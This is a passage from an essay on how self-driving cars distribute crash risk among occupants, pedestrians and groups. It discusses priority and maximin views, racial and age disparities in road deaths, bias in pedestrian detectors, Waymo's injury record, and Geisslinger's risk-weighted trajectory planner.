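| After: levelled down | 120 | 120 | 240 | Minimising harm, priority and maximin: another policy would save far more people, including walkers |

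Both groups are safer than before under all three policies. But 100 more car users die each year under levelling down than under putting occupants first, and no fewer pedestrians die. A policy can therefore make everyone safer than before and still be a very bad choice, so we also need to compare it with the other policies available now.

Lippert-Rasmussen's objection to strict equality is convincing, because strict equality favours the policy with by far the most deaths. But people can object to putting occupants first without being strict egalitarians. The priority view holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It does not support levelling down, which benefits nobody. Sharing the risk leads to 40 more deaths among car users and 35 fewer among walkers. On the priority view, this is worthwhile if preventing a walker's death counts at least 40/35, or about 1.14, times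 as much as preventing a car user's.

Maximin is more extreme than priority. Applied to the groups' death rates, it implies that sharing the risk is better than putting occupants first even if sharing led to 119 car-user deaths a year instead of 60, because the higher of the two rates would still fall from 120 to 119. Saving 35 walkers would hardly justify 99 extra deaths among car users, so priority is more plausible.

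Lippert-Rasmussen says that group averages can mislead. Some walkers live beside quiet parks, and others cross a main road four times a day. A group's average risk can suggest that somebody may have a complaint, but the complaint belongs to the people who face the high risk. His point about the overall distribution would be more reassuring if walkers were better off in other ways, but many people walk because they can't afford a car.

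### Who imposes the risk

So far we have treated safety as a good to distribute, like income. But traffic risk comes from other people, who benefit from imposing it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. He accepts that other considerations can override this right, and tries out several rules for when they do.

If a greater benefit to anyone were enough to justify a risk, a factory could endanger its neighbours' health whenever the rest of the country gained more than they lost. If the benefit had to go to the person at risk, one resident of Stockholm could stop all the city's traffic, since strangers' driving does her no good. Drivers can justify some of the danger they pose to one another by reciprocity, because each accepts a risk from the others in return for being allowed to drive, but this doesn't justify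 endangering someone who never drives. Hansson therefore considers a broader rule, which permits a risk if it is part of a social system that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it.

The argument that everyone is safer rests on much the same idea. As a counterexample, Hansson imagines a society in which one class of workers leads a protected life and the other does all the dangerous jobs. The lower class is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The arrangement still seems unjust, even though everyone gains. His final rule requires the system to be equitable as well, so that people at risk get a fair share of its advantages.

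In the table, cars that put occupants first save 140 people each year, but only 30 of them are walkers, even though walkers were in more danger to begin with. When the cars share the risk, they save 135 people each year, including 65 walkers.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it doesn't determine whether 65 out of 135 is enough. Walkers might deserve more than half because they endanger others so little. But under the rule, a company that shows its cars reduce deaths overall must still give good reasons for exposing this particular pedestrian to the risk.

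### Disadvantages with a history

The origin of a disadvantage can matter as well as its size. Hellman argues that a person or institution compounds an injustice by acting on a past wrong, or on its direct effects, in a way that makes the harm worse or more entrenched. Her main example is Amy, who is more likely to die in the coming year because her partner has abused her. A life insurer that prices risk accurately will charge her more because of the abuse, which adds a financial harm to the one her partner caused.

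In another example, Aliyah lacks skills because her school received an unjustly small share of public money. Hellman thinks an employer who rejects her because of her skills, rather than because of the injustice, still bears some responsibility for deepening the harm. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) finds the same idea in a 1969 court decision against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

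Suppose a city has neglected the crossings in a Black neighbourhood for decades because officials cared little about the residents, who now cross wherever they can. A self-driving car that expects this and slows down does not compound the injustice. But if the car gives less protection to anybody crossing illegally, it uses an effect of the neglect as a reason to put the residents in more danger. Kauppinen's liability rule might excuse them, since he considers people liable only if they could have avoided the danger without an unreasonable burden, but a car that could detect only jaywalking couldn't make that exception.

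An unequal pattern of risk could be unjust even if the car's information about the residents is accurate. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson that error-free decisions can be unfair when groups are already unequal. In the paper's example, a bank that lends only to wealthy people makes few mistakes, but people from poorer families never get a loan to invest in a business.

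Hellman's objection still applies even if the neighbourhood is safer than before. She thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, even though Amy can turn the offer down and so is no worse off than if the company had never existed. The relevant comparison must therefore be with the ordinary price the insurer could have offered. Likewise, we should compare the walkers' 120 deaths with the 85 they would suffer if the cars shared the risk, as well as with the 150 before.

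Hellman's principle gives a reason against a decision, but stronger reasons can outweigh it, and she accepts that it may make a difference only in close cases. It also concerns injustice rather than misfortune, although she leaves open whether misfortune should count too. An old man is more likely to die in a collision because of his age, not because anybody wronged him, so he would have a better claim under the priority view. And if software treats every crossing alike but people in one neighbourhood cross more often, the software isn't basing any decision on a past injustice. Any complaint about compounding injustice would then be better directed at the city than at the car company.

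### Is a fair chance beforehand enough?

People don't have an equal chance of occupying every position in a crash. An 80-year-old who walks to the shops because she can't afford a car never had a chance of being the young passenger. Gogoll and Müller's argument for minimising harm relies on an imaginary person who is equally likely to occupy any position. It therefore doesn't show that real people had a fair chance beforehand, which some might think would make an unequal result acceptable.

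An unequal pattern of risk may be unjust even if everyone had a real chance of avoiding the greater risk. Suppose Amir and Bea cycle along the same road for 20 years, and a company can't avoid exposing one of them to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year. It could toss a coin once and put the loser at risk for all 20 years, or toss again every year. At the start, each cyclist has about a 1% chance of dying under either method. But if the company tosses only once, the loser then faces a risk of about 2% and the other cyclist faces none.

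If Amir loses that toss, he can reasonably ask for another one the following year. Although the first toss was fair, it doesn't give the company a reason to keep using its result, because next year's risk hasn't fallen on anyone yet and another toss would take almost no effort. "You have already had your chance" would be a good answer if they had drawn lots for a kidney, because once a patient has received it there is nothing left to share.

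Repeated tosses don't solve the problem if some people face them more often, as people who walk everywhere do. We therefore have to judge fairness by a person's total exposure to risk, not one encounter at a time. Liu suggests using chance to break up patterns of harm, but he calls adding randomness a "lazy approach" that wouldn't deal with the underlying coordination between cars.

Spreading a risk can also cause too many extra deaths. Hansson describes a gas leak in a factory. A repairman can stop it but would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, or ten expected deaths. Hansson thinks it can be rational to spare the repairman because sending him would be unfair. Many people would not accept nine extra deaths for the sake of fairness, but spreading the risks of ordinary driving usually causes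 far fewer extra deaths relative to the number of people involved. In the table, it causes five a year among two million people.

Repeated losses are also a reason to doubt that the chances were equal. If two groups of pedestrians had equal chances, the same group would fare worse in all ten of ten cities only about once in 500 times. A company that saw this pattern should look for a cause before attributing it to chance.

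## What evidence is there that the risk falls unequally?

Human drivers in the United States kill members of some groups far more often than others. Some software that self-driving cars could use also makes unequal mistakes, such as missing children more often than adults. Neither finding shows that self-driving cars injure people unequally. A car that misses a child in one image has other chances to detect her, and the driverless taxis now on the road have injured too few pedestrians for anyone to compare groups.

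### Deaths on the road today

In 2023, 40,901 people died on American roads, according to the *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *Race and Ethnicity* (2025) breaks down the 2021 deaths by race. The table shows deaths per 100,000 people. NHTSA calculated the rates in the first column, and those in the other two are its death counts divided by its population figures.

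| Group | All road deaths | Pedestrians | Motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.5 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Black | 17.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 11.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| White | 11.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Asian | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Black people died at about 1.6 times the white rate overall and 2.5 times the white rate on foot, but at about the same rate on motorcycles. About 13% of the deaths fall outside the main categories, often because the records were incomplete, so all the rates are slightly too low. NHTSA also leaves out crashes on private property, such as parking lots. Xu (2023), of the National Center for Health Statistics, counted 8,392 pedestrian deaths in 2021, compared with NHTSA's 7,470. Xu's age-adjusted pedestrian death rate for American Indian and Alaska Native people was 8.2 per 100,000.

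A group can have a higher death rate per person because its members travel more or because they face more danger on each mile. To separate the two, Raifman and Choma (2022), in *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*, divided average annual deaths from 2016 to 2018 by the distances people reported in a national travel survey. Black Americans died at a rate of about 41 per 100 million miles walked, compared with about 19 for white Americans. For cycling, the rates were about 34 and 8, although the Black rate could plausibly be from 22 to 74 because the survey included few Black cyclists.

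Black Americans walked about 72 miles a year and white Americans about 82, so walking farther doesn't explain the gap in pedestrian deaths. Rates per person can mislead, most clearly for cycling. Each mile cycled was around 4.5 times as deadly for Black Americans as for white Americans. Because Black Americans rode about a quarter as far, they were only 1.25 times as likely to die while cycling, according to an earlier estimate cited by Raifman and Choma.

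Miles are an imperfect measure of exposure, since a mile beside a six-lane road involves many more cars than a mile through quiet streets. The survey data were also messy. Raifman and Choma discarded walks of more than 30 miles, which made up a quarter of all the miles walked in the survey, mostly because of five supposed walks of over 1,000 miles.

Black car occupants also died at 1.8 times the white rate per mile. Drivers rarely know the race of people in other cars, so how they treat Black pedestrians can't explain the whole gap. Raifman and Choma mention poor walking and cycling infrastructure, slower emergency response and worse medical care as possible causes, but they didn't test them. Differences in seat belt use may also contribute. NHTSA reports that 59% of the Black car occupants who died in 2021 were not wearing a seat belt, compared with 50% of all occupants who died. Self-driving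 cars could prevent many of these crashes, but they wouldn't fix missing crossings or slow ambulances, so some of the racial gap could remain even if the software treated everyone alike.

The risk also varies with age and sex. In *Motor Vehicle Traffic-Related Pedestrian Deaths*, which covers 2001 to 2010, Naumann and Beck (2013) found that 6.35 in every 100,000 men aged 85 or over died as pedestrians each year. The rate was 2.29 for males of all ages and 0.83 for boys under 15. For females, it was 0.92, less than half the male rate.

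The evidence on income is less exact. NHTSA takes race from death certificates but gives no comparable breakdown by income. A 2026 paper, *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens*, cites many studies in which poorer people make up a disproportionate share of crash deaths and injuries. It suggests that poorer teenagers may have less access to driving lessons and safer cars. Neither would explain why poorer pedestrians are at greater risk, which matters more for judging how a fleet treats people outside its cars.

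### Whom the detectors miss

A self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian before it can give her room. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images taken by cameras on cars. The images came from four datasets, three European and one American. Four of the detectors were general-purpose ones that also recognise cars and traffic lights, and four were specifically for pedestrians. The researchers included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Two annotators labelled each person's age and sex, and a third person settled disagreements. The skin-tone labels came with the American dataset.

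A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Li and colleagues counted a person as detected if that box overlapped enough with the correct one. The table shows the average percentage of people that the eight detectors missed.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
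| Light-skinned people | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The rows are comparable only within each pair, because the annotators could judge age for more people than they could judge sex, and the skin-tone figures come from one dataset.

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Relative to the adult miss rate, it was larger for some of the best detectors. Faster RCNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet, the least accurate, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. A company that tracked only its overall miss rate could easily overlook the gap, because children made up just 3% of the pedestrians with an age label.

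Li and colleagues think children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. A 1.2-metre child looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult who is 1.5 times as far away. If detection depended only on apparent height, a car that first detected the adult at 60 metres would not detect the child until it was 40 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, about as long as many drivers take to see a hazard and start braking.

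The test shows that a component can be much worse at detecting children than adults, but we can't use its miss rates to estimate how many more children a car would hit. The rates are for single images, and a moving car takes many images each second. Misses in successive images are related, because a child who is too small to detect in one image will still be small a fraction of a second later. If misses were unrelated, a detector with the average rates in the table would miss a child ten times in a row about once in 3,800 attempts, and an adult about once in 1.8 million, so taking more images would make both failures rare but far more unequal. Many self-driving cars also use radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark.

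### Skin tone, sex and disability

Skin tone has attracted more public attention than age, largely because of a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues that tested two general-purpose detectors on one dataset. According to Moura's summary in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), standard models were more precise for people with lighter skin, even when the pedestrian was in clear view and good light.

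Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, with detectors missing light-skinned people 0.44 percentage points more often. But that average combines opposite results from two types of detector. General-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, and three of the four gaps were statistically significant. Pedestrian-specific detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points on average, though none of those gaps was significant. The results vary too much between detectors to support a general claim that self-driving cars can't detect dark-skinned people, or that the problem has gone away.

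The night figures for skin tone are especially uncertain because, judging by the published percentages, they appear to rest on only 119 dark-skinned people. If a detector misses about half of them, its miss rate is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points in either direction, so a gap of several points could easily go undetected.

The difference between men and women was 0.09 points by day, but in the night images all eight detectors missed women more often, six of them significantly. Li and colleagues worry that this could make women less safe after dark. They don't identify a cause. A car with lidar might not have the same problem.

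The people these detectors miss most often differ from the people human drivers kill most often. Men had a higher pedestrian death rate than women and a much higher one than boys under 15. So a car that relied on such a detector might create a new inequality instead of reproducing the present one. Old people had the highest pedestrian death rates in Naumann and Beck's figures, but the test doesn't show how often detectors miss them, because it grouped everyone from young adults to 90-year-olds together.

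There is less evidence about disability. Moura, writing for an American disability rights organisation, describes a researcher who showed a driving model images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether a commercial car would make the same mistake.

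Moura also notes that the datasets used to train and test detectors contain few disabled people, which makes such failures hard to measure. If a dataset has no labels for wheelchair users, a detector could miss most of them and still get an excellent score. Collecting more images would help, but Moura warns that labelling people as disabled could expose them to surveillance and discrimination.

Moura blames such failures on designers' decisions rather than on some people being inherently harder to recognise. This explanation is persuasive for the wheelchair user, who was presumably in plain view. It is only partly true of children, since a small body takes up fewer pixels. But designers still decide how far away a car must be able to detect a child before they let it drive at 50 km/h.

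### Learning from human drivers

A car that detects everyone equally well could still treat them differently if it learned to drive by imitating people. In the Portland crosswalk experiment by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, Black pedestrians waited about a third longer than white ones. Coughenour and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Las Vegas in 2017, with one Black woman and one white woman crossing at two crosswalks. At the crosswalk in the richer neighbourhood, more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the white woman was.

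The Las Vegas result is closer to a measure of danger than waiting time at the kerb, which is mainly a delay unless it leads someone to cross in a small gap in traffic. But with only one walker of each race, the researchers couldn't entirely separate the effect of race from the effect of how each woman walked or stood. Both experiments also took place at very few crosswalks.

Whether software would pick up this habit depends on what information reaches the part that chooses a path. In a car that works in separate stages, the detector may pass on only a pedestrian's position and speed, in which case the planning stage can't respond to skin colour. But a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands could learn the habit even if nobody labelled pedestrians by race.

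Even the car that works in stages might learn a similar pattern from location. If drivers rarely stop at crosswalks on wide roads in Black neighbourhoods, a model that imitates them could learn not to stop on such roads. It would then treat Black and white pedestrians on the same road equally but protect Black pedestrians less overall.

Engineers could test for the first problem by showing a model the same crossing several times, changing only the pedestrian's appearance, and measuring how early it brakes. To test for the second, they would have to compare its behaviour across neighbourhoods.

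### Paying less for poorer victims

The legal scholar Bryan Casey has described a financial incentive for companies to expose some people to more risk than others. American courts usually include lost earnings in the damages for a death or serious injury, so a company tends to pay more if its car hits a high earner. If the company programs its cars to minimise legal costs, they will probably drive more carefully in rich areas.

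Suppose that slowing down on residential streets would prevent one death per billion miles, and that the extra time would cost the company 0.4 cents a mile. Suppose also that the company pays $6 million in damages for a death in a rich neighbourhood and $2 million for a death in a poor one. Slowing down would then save 0.6 cents a mile in damages in the rich neighbourhood and 0.2 cents in the poor one, so a company that cared only about money would slow down only in the rich one. It could do this using a map, without knowing anything about individual pedestrians.

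If people in the poor neighbourhood earned less because of past discrimination, this would also be a clear case of what Hellman calls compounding injustice. The US Department of Transportation avoids the problem in its calculations by assigning the same value to preventing any death.

Casey describes an incentive but doesn't show that companies act on it, and other costs weaken that incentive. Damages for pain and suffering don't depend directly on earnings. A jury that learned a company had deliberately driven faster past poor people's homes might punish it heavily. Losing permission to operate can also cost far more than any one lawsuit. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. But these pressures are strongest when a crash gets attention, and small differences in speed between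 neighbourhoods might never get any.

### The injury record of driverless taxis

Waymo has published the most detailed record of injuries involving driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its number of injury crashes with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

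| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The ranges in the last column, calculated from Waymo's counts, allow for chance variation in its crashes but treat the human figures as exact. They overlap a good deal, so we can't conclude that pedestrians have benefited more than motorcyclists.

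The human figures include an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes for human drivers would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 89%.

The results have also been fairly stable as the fleet has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the analysis found reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

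Researchers outside the company have reached a similar conclusion. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent. According to the summary, there are no comparable rates for other companies because they have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

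Waymo's crash record so far shows no sign that its cars favour their occupants over everyone else, which was one of the inequalities Liu predicted. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20% of those expected from human drivers, so these road users have benefited at least as much as people in cars.

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so these miles should raise the share of injuries among people outside the car. That share fell anyway, so the empty miles make the result more reassuring.

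The benefits also differ between cities, but they haven't widened the gaps between them. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. Los Angeles had the smallest reduction in injury crashes, at 65%.

None of these comparisons separates people by race or income. Waymo publishes its mileage for small areas of each city, along with the zip codes of most crashes, so researchers could combine these with census data to compare neighbourhoods. But seven pedestrian crashes are far too few to show whether the risk is unequal. If poor neighbourhoods accounted for a fifth of all encounters with pedestrians and every encounter were equally dangerous, we would expect 1.4 of the seven crashes to happen there, compared with 2.3 if each encounter there were twice as dangerous as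 elsewhere.

### What a clean record can show

A group may have no injuries because the cars are safe for it or because the cars haven't met enough of its members. Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is

$$P(0)=e^{-rn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has no crashes in *n* miles, the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with its record, known as the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*. This applies to three of Waymo's five areas, where it had no crashes causing serious injury or death. The rates in the table are per million miles.

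| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's cars have had no such crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, they are almost certainly safer than human drivers by this measure. In Atlanta, their crash rate could still be higher than the human rate, because drivers with the average human crash rate would have no such crashes over the distance Waymo has driven there about 15% of the time.

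The same problem arises within a city. If a tenth of the Los Angeles miles were in its poorest neighbourhoods, the upper bound for those neighbourhoods would be ten times higher, at about 0.45 per million miles, or three times the human rate for the whole city. So the fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall without giving us good evidence that it was safer for people in those neighbourhoods. We couldn't rule out that they were in more danger, though this wouldn't be evidence that they were.

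Deaths are even rarer. NHTSA's *State Traffic Data* gives a national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, which would mean three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. Over that distance, if pedestrians made up the same share of deaths as they did nationally in 2021, human drivers would have killed about 0.6 pedestrians, including about 0.1 Black pedestrians.

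Based on those national figures, a fleet would have to drive about 6.6 billion miles without killing any Black pedestrians before the upper bound on its rate of such deaths fell to the rate for human drivers. Waymo's total rose from 220.6 million miles in March 2026 to 271.3 million in June. At that pace, Waymo would need roughly another 30 years to reach 6.6 billion, though its fleet is growing quickly. National rates are only a rough guide to the cities where Waymo operates, but a more exact figure would hardly change the conclusion.

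Data on how self-driving cars pass pedestrians would provide evidence much sooner than data on deaths would. Each car measures its speed and its distance from every pedestrian it detects, and a fleet passes vastly more people than it injures. With those measurements, a researcher could find out within weeks whether the cars drove 20 centimetres closer to people in one neighbourhood than in another. Waymo's public downloads cover crashes and miles, but not how closely its cars pass people.

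## Can driving software be made to share risk fairly?

Engineers have written software that shares risk more evenly among the people around a car. In simulation, it protects pedestrians and cyclists better than software designed to protect only the car's passengers, and total harm stays about the same. But it balances risk one scene at a time, so some people can still face far more danger than others over a year, even if the car is fair in every scene.

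### From a path to a risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that scores paths partly by how they distribute risk. Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. It sets aside paths that are physically impossible or too dangerous, scores the rest with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score.

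A neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a bell-shaped probability distribution around the most likely position. The planner then estimates the probability of a collision by adding up the probability that lies within the space the car will occupy. This estimate accounts for uncertainty about where people will go, but not for the chance that the car has failed to detect someone.

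The harm estimate comes from American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses *m*, and *u* is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and in what direction, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B}$$

A 1,500 kg car that hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second changes the pedestrian's speed by about 9.5 metres per second and its own by about 0.5. The planner converts this change into a harm score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance of a serious injury:

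$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The coefficients *c* come from the crash records. They differ between people inside vehicles and people outside them, so the same jolt counts as more harmful to a cyclist than to a driver. The formula ignores age and sex. In the records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because the driver's side is more often occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides equal so that the planner wouldn't underestimate the harm to front-seat passengers.

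A person's risk on a given path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment along it.

### A limit and four costs

The planner first compares these risks with a maximum acceptable risk. If any path stays below this limit, the car must choose one that does, using a cost function that also includes comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, the car chooses based on risk alone.

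In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) shows the effect of a risk limit on a car that comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road while trucks approach in the other lane. The car overtakes if there is no limit, but stays behind the scooter if the limit is 1 in 10 million, even though nobody has programmed a rule about overtaking. A limit is also one way to handle the case of the car stuck behind a cyclist, where the experts' ranking gave no number for how much risk is justified to avoid a delay. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that to public debate.

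Four terms then determine how the planner distributes risk among *n* people, where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the risk to person *i*:

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}R_i\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$$

$$J_M=\left[\max_i H_i\right]^{\gamma}\qquad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, so keeping it low minimises total risk. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average gap between two people's risks. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and the exponent γ brings it into a similar range to the other terms. *J*<sub>M</sub> is a version of maximin, but it leaves out probability, whereas Leben's rule for crashes compares people's chances of survival.

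*J*<sub>R</sub> concerns responsibility. The planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner treats that road user as partly responsible and sets *r*<sub>i</sub> above 0. Drivers also get a small *r*<sub>i</sub> for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road.

The planner combines the terms with weights *w*:

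$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

This version comes from Geisslinger's thesis. The 2022 preprint has a misprint in which the last term repeats *J*<sub>B</sub>, and this would cancel the total-risk term altogether. In the correct version, the first and last terms add up to

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i(1-r_i)R_i$$

The risk to a responsible person therefore has less weight in the total. Because *r*<sub>i</sub> is always below 1, that weight never falls to zero, and endangering someone as a punishment never improves the total.

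To set the other weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey of nine questions. In each, participants chose between two ways of distributing probabilities and injuries between two strangers. From 247 usable sets of answers, he calculated average weights of about 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst injury and 0.12 for equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers of 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. Most participants were young men and most were German, and their individual weights varied widely. Geisslinger accepts that an average of such different views is a compromise rather than a consensus.

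### One choice between two paths

Suppose a car can take one of two paths past a motorcyclist. The table shows invented risks per million, and its last column applies Geisslinger's weights to the mean and the gap. The worst possible injury is the same on both paths, so the term for it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Path | Passenger | Motorcyclist | Mean | Gap | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
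| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.07 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.98 |

Path A has the lower total risk and path B is more equal. The car takes path B, as it would whenever the weight on equality is more than a sixth of the weight on total risk. If the fleet made this choice ten million times, path B would lead to 20 more injured passengers and 10 fewer injured motorcyclists than path A. On the priority view, this trade-off would be worthwhile only if sparing a motorcyclist mattered at least twice as much as sparing a passenger.

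If the motorcyclist has run a red light, the planner discounts his risk in the total. Once his *r* exceeds about 0.36, path A scores better and he faces the higher risk. Geisslinger leaves the values of *r* open, although a small change in them can reverse the car's choice. The same discount would apply to people who cross illegally because their neighbourhood has no safe crossings. Hellman would call this compounding an injustice. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner couldn't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

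### The results in simulation

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many deliberately difficult. The table shows the total harm from all collisions, with one unit equal to roughly one serious injury. The figures for other people are his total for everyone outside the car minus his figure for vulnerable road users.

| What the planner minimises | Harm to the car's occupants | Vulnerable road users | Other people | Total |
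|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst injury only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Risk to its own occupants only | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, by 56%. It increased harm to the car's own occupants by 6% and to other people, mostly in other vehicles, by about a third, so the occupants bore only part of the added harm.

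Most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk. The planner that minimised only total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the combined one, with slightly less harm overall, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. Minimising only inequality protected them best, but for every unit of harm it spared them, it added nearly nine units to everyone else. This may be partly because a planner can reduce inequality by endangering the safer person, which is known as levelling down. Of the five planners that considered risk, the one that minimised only the worst injury was the least successful, even for the vulnerable people it might seem to favour.

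Setting a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 1 in a million reduced it less, to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects the stricter limit did worse because the other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down or stops. Because the paths are fixed, he also couldn't test the responsibility term.

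These results are less robust than the table suggests. In the 2022 preprint, which gave the principles equal weight, vulnerable road users faced lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, but the harm to people outside the car was similar. The critical scenarios also don't represent ordinary traffic. In February 2023, the researchers' university said the software had until then been validated in simulation, and announced plans for road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

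Geisslinger also noticed that the ethical and selfish planners usually chose almost the same path, so the difference between them became clear only over many scenarios.

According to a later engineering paper, the philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo argue in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other. Conflict between the principles isn't necessarily a fault, since the weights are meant to settle such conflicts. The objection about context is stronger, at least for maximin. Rawls used maximin to choose the basic principles of a society, and it is hard to see why it should apply to the worst injury that could happen in the next two seconds.

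### Risk as other people face it

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), who report this criticism in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, also criticise planners for usually estimating risk from the car's viewpoint. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The planner has the car's intended path and may correctly calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do.

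Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party and in how well each can predict the other. The first criticism seems unfair, because the planner's harm formula accounts for mass and protection. The second is right, because the planner uses the car's predictions of other people but not their predictions of the car.

Their own planner calculates two risk costs, one from the car's viewpoint (*J*<sub>e</sub>) and one from everyone else's (*J*<sub>a</sub>). It can minimise either one or their average, the collective cost:

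$$J_c=\frac{J_e+J_a}{2}$$

The simulations covered 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway. Each scenario was run seven times, once with the car's viewpoint alone and three times with each of the two other settings, at three levels of uncertainty about what the car would do.

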